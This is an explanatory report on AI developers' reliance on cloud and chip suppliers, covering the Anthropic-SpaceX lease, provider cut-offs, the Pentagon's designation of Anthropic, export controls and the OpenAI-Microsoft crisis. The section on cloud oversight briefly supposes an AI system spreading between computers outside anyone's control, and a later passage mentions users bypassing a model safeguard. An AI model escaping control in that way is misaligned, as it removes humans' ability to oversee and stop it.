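On 28 May, Musk gave a different account of the contract's length. According to CNA, he said SpaceX had agreed only to a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

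The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* notes that SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease. SpaceX also told investors in the filing that it had enough capacity for both its own models and these contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. Eight days later, Musk warned that the company might not always have enough.

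Musk's promise of an off-ramp may also be less reliable than a written term. In early May, xAI had given less than two weeks' notice that it would retire eight of its models. Willison quotes a customer who had just paid to move to one of them and vowed never to depend on an xAI product again. SpaceX has more reason to treat Anthropic well, because Anthropic is far more valuable to it than that customer was, but a contract would protect Anthropic even if Musk changed his mind.

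The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, explains most of the differences between these accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the agreements have initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, during which neither company can cancel. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. The companies amended the agreements several times between May and October but kept the 90-day right, and an updated prospectus of 10 November gave the same terms. Musk's 180 days would have ended in early November if counted from early May, so either the period began later or the amendments extended it.

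The contract also grew. The terms SpaceX disclosed in May, which already covered capacity in both Colossus 1 and the larger Colossus 2, were worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The contract's maximum value rose to $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus and $120.5 billion in the public one. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's estimate that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

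Anthropic and SpaceX have committed to much less than the maximum of $120.5 billion. If either company gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027. Even if Anthropic kept all the capacity until the end of June, it would pay about $22 billion for the seven months from December, less than a fifth of the maximum.

The two companies have the same right to leave, but which one can use it to bargain depends on the market. If the rent for similar chips rose by 20%, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid another $620 million a month. If rents fell by 20%, Anthropic could demand an equal discount. Anthropic could move its software in ninety days but could not build a data centre in that time, so in a shortage it would have to find chips that somebody else was willing to give up.

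SpaceX would also lose about $37 billion a year in rent, which it increasingly relies on, unless it found another tenant. On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts suggested that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX*. A week later he said that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted much more capacity, IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports. These remarks are weak evidence of either company's plans, because both have reason to sound willing to end the arrangement while they might still renegotiate it.

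There is no public evidence that Musk has used the lease to change how Anthropic trains or releases its models. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He attributed the remaining risk more to Musk's record of changing his mind than to the deal's terms. This risk gives Anthropic a reason to be careful even if Musk never makes a demand.

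### Suppliers that see their rivals' accounts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, like SpaceX, rent computing power to Anthropic and develop competing AI models. They also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It says they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

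Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) explains that the providers could use this visibility when deciding how much compute to give Anthropic and how hard to promote Claude. For example, a provider that saw Anthropic charging a large customer more than expected could offer that customer its own model for slightly less. It might also guess from a sudden increase in demand for chips that Anthropic was about to train a new model.

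Anthropic could lose sales as well as compute in a dispute with one of these providers. Customers who bought Claude through their cloud accounts provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A provider could therefore hurt Anthropic by promoting Claude less or passing on payments late, without interrupting its access to rented chips.

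A provider that sells its own AI model loses less money by cutting off a competing developer, because some of the developer's customers may switch to the provider's model. Suppose a provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from renting chips to a developer. If cutting the developer off would bring in $1.5 billion a year in profit from customers who switched, the provider's net loss would be $500 million a year. A provider with no AI model to sell would lose the full $2 billion.

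Owning shares in the developer has the opposite effect. Amazon has an economic stake of about 9% in Anthropic. If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Amazon would lose about $9 billion on it, far more than it would gain in the example above. Google, which has at least 6.6%, would lose at least $6.6 billion. These stakes make it hard to believe that either company would cut Anthropic off outright.

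Smaller acts of favouritism are more plausible. A provider short of chips might reserve the newest ones for its own researchers and offer Anthropic more capacity six months later. The delay would only slightly reduce the value of the provider's shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that the provider had delayed the capacity to help its own models. A contract for a fixed amount of capacity would not prevent this, because it would not cover the additional capacity Anthropic wanted.

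The prospectus is evidence of what could happen, but it doesn't show that the providers have done any of these things. Companies selling shares list many possible problems, partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding any. Anthropic also told investors that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. If so, Anthropic would have reason to tolerate some unfavourable treatment before switching providers.

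### Cut-offs that providers chose

Some cut-offs follow government orders, such as sanctions, but providers have also stopped serving customers on their own judgement. In January 2021, Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Over several weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night, and the suspension took the whole site offline.

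Parler sued on 11 January, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Ten days later a federal judge in Seattle declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The judge noted that the contract also allowed Amazon to act immediately, and that Parler had not denied breaking Amazon's rules. Amazon's current standard terms are a little more generous, allowing immediate termination for such a breach only if the customer cannot fix it or has not done so within 30 days of suspension. But suspension still takes effect at once, so a company in Parler's position would go offline just as quickly.

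Parler returned on 15 February through SkySilk, a small American cloud company, after five weeks offline. It needed only ordinary web servers, which many companies rent out, but other suppliers had dropped it at about the same time, and Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores. Parler relaunched with new moderation rules, and Apple let the app return in May after Parler agreed not to show iPhone users posts flagged as hateful. Parler therefore made its clearest concession to Apple, which could still offer it a place in the App Store.

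Microsoft made a narrower cut in September 2025. The previous month, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. After an internal review, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but kept providing others, including cybersecurity.

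By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had done so within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. That speed is plausible, because the recordings reportedly took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could transfer in about a week. An Israeli official said that Microsoft's decision had not harmed the army's operations.

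Microsoft cut off services whose use it considered a breach of its rules, but there is no sign that this stopped the surveillance. The press reports had given the unit several weeks' warning, and other companies sell similar storage. An AI developer with the same warning could move its models and data just as easily, but it would have much more trouble replacing 220,000 GPUs. A cut-off by a cloud provider is therefore much more dangerous to a customer that needs scarce chips at once than to one that mainly needs storage.

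### Should providers police AI developers?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use cloud providers' position to help enforce rules on advanced AI. Governments depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and a developer may have reason to hide a violation. Its cloud provider has independent information and can act on it. The law gives banks a similar role in preventing money laundering by requiring them to identify customers, keep records and stop certain payments.

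The proposal gives providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from attack | Prevent thieves from copying a model |
| Record keeper | Keep basic records of who uses how much compute | Help investigators trace a harmful system |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some facts about their work | Confirm that a developer has reported a large training job |
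| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off customers who break the rules | Refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence |

Providers already know from their billing records which customer rented how many chips and for how long, and they have basic technical data on how hard the chips worked. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this information to tell whether a customer is training an advanced model and to estimate how much compute the job has used.

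The estimate is simple. If a customer uses N chips, each capable of s operations a second, at an average fraction u of their top speed for t seconds, the total number of operations is

N × s × u × t.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A customer using 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their top speed, would reach that number in about 29 days. The provider knows the number of chips, their specifications and how long the customer used them. If it does not know how close the chips came to their top speed, it can assume they ran at full speed to calculate the most compute the job could have used.

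This method can fail if a developer splits its work among several providers. Four providers that each see a quarter of a training job might all conclude that the job falls below the threshold, unless they share their records or report them to the same authority. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers still need better ways to detect attempts at evasion.

A provider cannot tell from bills and technical measurements what data a customer used for training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It would need to see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects data even from the provider, might eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing its secrets. Microsoft faced a similar limit in its review of the Israeli unit. It said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied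 on its own business records, which supported parts of the press reports.

The US government had started building a small part of this system. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to American customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a future scheme would need a new legal basis.

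Willison objects that Musk's condition would let a private owner judge harm without answering to anyone. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, providers would mainly enforce rules that a government had made, whereas Musk claimed the right to apply a standard that he had not defined. A developer can read a law before releasing a model and challenge an official decision in court, but it cannot know in advance what Musk will consider harmful to humanity.

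But a public rule would not solve every problem with private enforcement. A provider might misread the rule, or use it as an excuse to punish a customer it wanted to pressure anyway. It would also have to enforce the rule against customers that compete with it. Google, which trains competing models in its own data centres, might decide whether Anthropic had broken a rule, and the records it used to check Anthropic's compliance could also reveal Anthropic's plans.

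Heim and colleagues expected the rules to have only a limited effect on competition, because they would apply only to providers and customers with very large AI workloads. Most businesses would be exempt, but the customers covered include the developers that compete most directly with their providers. The rules would also apply to companies that train models in their own data centres, so Google's internal training would be covered.

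Another objection is that providers can often act only by cutting off everything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has opposed content policing by companies that provide basic internet services, partly for this reason. Amazon could not remove individual posts from Parler, so it took the whole site down. A provider that closed an AI developer's account because of one dangerous model would also shut down its harmless ones and cut off the hospitals, schools and businesses that used them.

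Supporters can reply that waiting for a government may be worse. Microsoft acted within about seven weeks of the press report, though no court or regulator had ordered it to stop storing the recordings. If an AI system were spreading between computers outside anyone's control, even a few days might be too long. Heim and colleagues say a provider might, for example, disable a system that behaves like a computer worm.

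As safeguards, they also propose limiting the rules to the largest AI jobs and having providers rely on information that they mostly collect already and that does not reveal customers' secrets. Countries would also have to cooperate, or developers could move to places with weaker oversight. The Israeli unit's quick move to another provider suggests that providers would need to coordinate too, at least for work that does not need scarce chips.

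These measures protect privacy better than they protect a developer from a biased or mistaken decision. A law could address that by having a regulator or court make the decision and the provider only carry it out. The law could also prohibit the provider from sharing oversight records with its own AI teams, and require the provider to pay customers more for wrongful suspensions than the low caps in standard contracts allow.

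Providers would still need an emergency power for cases that could not wait. The law might let a provider suspend a dangerous system for a few days, then require the provider to restore service unless a regulator agreed with the decision. Even a short suspension could do damage that outlasts it. Railway, for example, lost about eight hours of normal service after Google's nine-minute mistake. A provider could limit the harm by pausing one training job or model before closing the whole account, if it could tell which of the customer's machines were running that job or model.

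## Governments acting through suppliers

A government can pressure an AI developer by ordering or persuading the developer's suppliers to cut it off. Suppliers that comply lose business to meet someone else's demand, so they have reason to do as little as the government will accept. In February 2026 the US defence secretary tried to stop every company that worked with the American military from doing business with Anthropic, including its main suppliers of compute. None of those suppliers is known to have cut Anthropic off.

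### How a state can use a supplier

Governments have several powers over suppliers. Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain products abroad. Sanctions prohibit dealings with named people or organisations. Procurement rules set conditions for companies that sell to the government, and these conditions can affect the rest of a contractor's business. The law firm Venable's note *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* gives the example of the "Huawei ban", under which federal contractors could not use certain telecommunications equipment even in work unrelated to the government. Congress had explicitly authorised that ban.

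Officials can also pressure a company informally by implying that its next contract or licence depends on its conduct. Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because there may be no written order.

| Power | What the supplier risks by refusing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Fines, prosecution and the loss of later licences | AI chips for China |
| Sanctions | Fines and prosecution | Email for an official of the International Criminal Court |
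| Procurement rules | Government contracts | The "Huawei ban" |
| Informal pressure | Future contracts and official goodwill | A hint that a contractor should drop a customer |

A supplier under such pressure must judge whether the threat is a bluff, just as a developer does when a supplier threatens it. If the developer is worth $3 billion to the supplier and there is an even chance that officials are bluffing, they must threaten a loss of more than $6 billion to make the supplier comply. Doubts about whether an order is legal make punishment less likely, so a supplier's lawyers can weaken a government's threat before the case reaches court. But a government can also make threats that a company could not, because it does not need to profit from carrying them out.

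### The declaration of 27 February

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

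Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict the use of its products in defence contracts, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because together they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

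Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave his own department up to six months to stop using Claude.

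Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026) reports that the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million but received $2 million under it in 2025. Its total sales were running at $14 billion a year. The danger was that the companies Anthropic depended on also worked with the military.

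| Company | Its business with Anthropic | What a complete ban would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor, cloud provider, chip designer and seller of Claude | Rented data centres, access to Trainium chips and sales of Claude |
| Google | Investor, cloud provider, chip designer and seller of Claude | Rented data centres, access to TPUs and sales of Claude |
| Microsoft | Investor, cloud provider and seller of Claude | Rented data centres and Claude in Microsoft's products |
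| Nvidia | Investor and chip designer | Direct sales and joint engineering work |

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that Amazon, Google and Nvidia would also have to sell their shares if Hegseth got his way, and called this "attempted corporate murder". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that a ban covering all the military's contractors would be "a death blow".

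A government can make competing suppliers act together, which greatly increases the damage. Anthropic could have asked Google for more capacity if only Amazon had left, but it would have had almost nowhere to go if all four had left at once, since Oracle and SpaceX also work for the Pentagon.

The ban would have been expensive for the suppliers too. If Amazon already held its present stake of about 9%, that stake was worth about $34 billion at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, and Amazon could have lost much of that in a forced sale. The Pentagon's main cloud contract allows orders of up to $9 billion in total, shared between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On these sums alone, Amazon might have done better to give up the contract, but it also sells to other federal agencies and needs the government's goodwill in many other matters.

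Lawyers doubted from the start that Hegseth could impose the ban on commercial activity. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the same day, Anthropic argued that he had no authority over what contractors did outside their Pentagon work. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), called the ban "flatly illegal". Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, expected courts to reject such a ban quickly but told Bloomberg that the Pentagon might try it anyway.

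### The narrower designation of March

On 4 March Anthropic received the formal decision, which was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for the military's national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the decision applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. For example, a contractor could not use Claude to write software for a missile but could still use it to write software for an airline.

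The designation restricted what the Pentagon's suppliers could buy from Anthropic but not what they could sell to it, so Amazon could keep renting chips to Anthropic.

By 6 March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had said they would keep offering Claude for work that did not involve the Pentagon. Google said it understood that the decision "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the designation and reached the same conclusion.

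In private, some of Anthropic's backers were more cautious. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, cites two unnamed people briefed on a meeting between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Hegseth, who said Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up. Amazon had a strong interest in protecting Anthropic, which was the largest user of its Trainium chips. One investor said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so silence was not always a sign of fear.

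A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia also supported Anthropic indirectly, publishing a letter on 4 March that expressed concern about the use of such designations in contract disputes but did not name the company. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), unnamed sources said investors were also contacting people in the administration to prevent a ban covering all contractors.

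Microsoft openly opposed the Pentagon, even though it is a major military contractor. In a court brief of 10 March, Microsoft (2026) asked for a temporary halt to the designation. It objected that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude while contractors had to act immediately. Contractors would have to find every product that used Claude, rebuild it and check that the new version still met their contracts. Microsoft faced this work because of a dispute between the Pentagon, its customer, and Anthropic, one of its suppliers.

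The designation also led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract for the US Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, warned that any start-up hoping to sell to the Pentagon would avoid Claude in advance. He also rejected the idea that the Pentagon had backed down, because he thought it had used the law as broadly as the law allowed.

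### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). A federal court in California heard the challenge under a 2010 defence procurement law, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | California | Washington |
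|---|---|---|
| Early decision | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Anthropic had won | Designation in force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

The California case also covered Hegseth's original post. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic, but argued that the court should not read his words literally, since he could not have meant to exceed his powers. Judge Rita Lin disagreed. She pointed out that the Pentagon chooses its contractors, so even without legal authority it could enforce the ban informally, by quietly giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

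Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. The California court found that the 2010 law was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon's fears were hard to believe because on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

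The Washington court accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic could influence its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not think this required malice. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory update them. They also concluded that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. The law firm asks whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud provider that threatened to stop service unless the government paid.

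The Pentagon also worried about suppliers' leverage over it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over his department, and Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic had influence because it set the terms and because the Pentagon would want its next model.

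On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. While the ruling stands, some contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to.

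Neither side has given way. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Why Anthropic kept its compute

Hegseth's post was the only one of these measures that threatened Anthropic's compute, and the Pentagon never turned that part into a formal order. The narrower designation came five days later, and by the end of that week the three largest cloud providers had said they would continue working with Anthropic. The California court suspended Hegseth's directive on 26 March, so a supplier that had cut Anthropic off in February would have given up a very large customer to obey a directive that lasted less than a month.

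The suppliers also had contracts with Anthropic. Obeying a valid law might have excused them from performing those contracts, but obeying a social media post with no legal basis might not have. They therefore risked being sued by Anthropic if they complied and losing government work if they refused.

The government needed Anthropic as well. Freedom Bunker reports that after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding weaknesses in software. Cutting off the company's access to compute would have deprived the government of both models.

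SpaceX's lease of its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic is good evidence that the wider ban had no force by May, because SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon and Hegseth's words would have covered it. The remaining designation did not keep investors away either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

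This outcome depended on the law at the time. Congress could authorise a wider ban, as it did with Huawei, which would leave cloud providers much less room to interpret the ban narrowly.

### The June order and Amazon's reported part

On 12 June 2026 the government acted against Anthropic directly, using export controls to order the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher, told Reuters that the order even stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from working on the models.

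Amazon may have contributed to the US government's crackdown on Anthropic's models. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
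| The government restricted the two models | Anthropic's public statement and news reports |
| Officials believed users could bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find software weaknesses | Anthropic's account of what the government believed |
| Jassy raised concerns beforehand | One unnamed person |
| His concerns led to the order | None published |

Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters. Even if the account is accurate, Jassy may not have asked for restrictions. He could have had an honest security concern, since Amazon sells Claude to its own customers and would share the blame for an attack. Amazon also develops competing models, but it earns money from Claude and owns part of Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from the withdrawal.

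The models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A supplier that persuades officials to restrict its customer can harm that customer without breaking a contract, but there is too little evidence to say that Amazon did this.

### Chip export controls on China

American export controls on AI chips are the longest-running example of a government acting through suppliers. In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, to slow China's development of advanced AI, especially for military use. Chinese developers could not end the restrictions by changing a product or signing a contract, so the controls are better evidence of how much a cut-off can weaken developers than of whether it can make them comply.

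Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed within the rules. The first was the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Both could do AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government closed this gap with a new measure:

score = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation.

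The US export rule of October 2023 restricted sales to China of most AI chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and many scoring between 2,400 and 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It had only 15% of the H100's calculating speed, but its memory was faster, so it remained useful for running trained models.

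Nvidia bore much of the cost of these changes. When the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer sell. That summer the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than three times the permitted score, in return for 25% of the revenue. Customers deciding whether to depend on American chips had to allow for policy changes by both governments.

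Chinese developers adapted in several ways, first by using chips they had stockpiled. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the ban. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The model's technical report gives a total of 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on those chips. Efficient methods let DeepSeek do more with the hardware it had, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the chip ban, not money.

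Other companies rented chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. American rules made it illegal to ship the chips to China but generally did not stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Cloud providers outside China therefore partly undid a restriction that Washington had imposed on chip designers, as did smugglers and the repair workshops that kept banned chips running inside China.

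China also made more of its own chips. Huawei's processors are slower than Nvidia's, so its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system could do about 1.7 times as many calculations as the Nvidia rack but used 3.9 times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, but limits on chipmaking machines and their servicing make it hard to produce enough processors.

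In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. About six months later, another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, released GLM-5, trained entirely on Huawei chips, according to Duffy in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Duffy judged that the Chinese models released around that time had many of the abilities of Claude and GPT at a fraction of the price.

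In late 2026 the best models anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Liang's remark suggests that the controls held Chinese developers back, and the smuggling and overseas rentals show how much those developers still wanted Nvidia's chips. But four years of restrictions have not stopped China from building advanced models, and they have given Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

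### The International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

Sanctions can also affect access to ordinary office software. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

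Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two accounts can both be true, because one person could lose his email while the court kept its service. Microsoft's statement doesn't specify who disconnected him or whether Microsoft insisted on it.

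Despite the sanctions, the court's judges refused an Israeli request in July 2025 to withdraw the warrants. The episode damaged trust in Microsoft. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, applied the sanctions by cutting off Nayara's email and other online tools. Nayara said Microsoft had given no warning and had blocked it from its own data, even though it had paid for its licences. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

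Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, eight days after the suspension, as the court was due to hear the case. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continued service with the European Union, but it did not publicly explain why it had concluded that it could restore Nayara's access. The lawsuit probably helped, because it made the suspension risky for Microsoft in India as well as in Europe. Khan had no such help from the courts of Microsoft's home country, whose government had sanctioned him.

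## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their dependence on single suppliers

As they grew, OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on large cloud companies that also invested in them. OpenAI accepted an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft and later negotiated an end to it, while Anthropic spread its work over several providers and kinds of chip. Each can now replace part of what any one cloud provider supplies. But they still depend on the same chip factories and memory makers, and depend on lenders more than they used to.

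### Microsoft's early hold on OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm in return for a share of its profits and an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of its models, according to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026). Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It also rented computing power to OpenAI at a steep discount, and by 2023 it was OpenAI's only cloud provider.

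Many of the internal details come from a 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission with Microsoft's help. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire quotes him as saying Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", which was partly why he wanted rights to OpenAI's technology.

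Those rights also meant that Microsoft had less to lose from a dispute with OpenAI. A cloud provider that cuts off a developer usually can no longer sell the developer's models, but Microsoft could have kept selling the OpenAI models it had licensed. *Where Dependence Sits* (Werner, 2026) points out that Anthropic has not given Amazon comparable rights. Amazon would therefore risk losing Claude in a serious dispute.

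### The crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the directors what Altman had done and, by his account, got no clear answer.

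Microsoft began preparing an alternative and within 24 hours had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reports. Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

On Sunday night the board refused to reinstate Altman and appointed a different interim chief executive. Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. The board agreed to take Altman back on Tuesday night.

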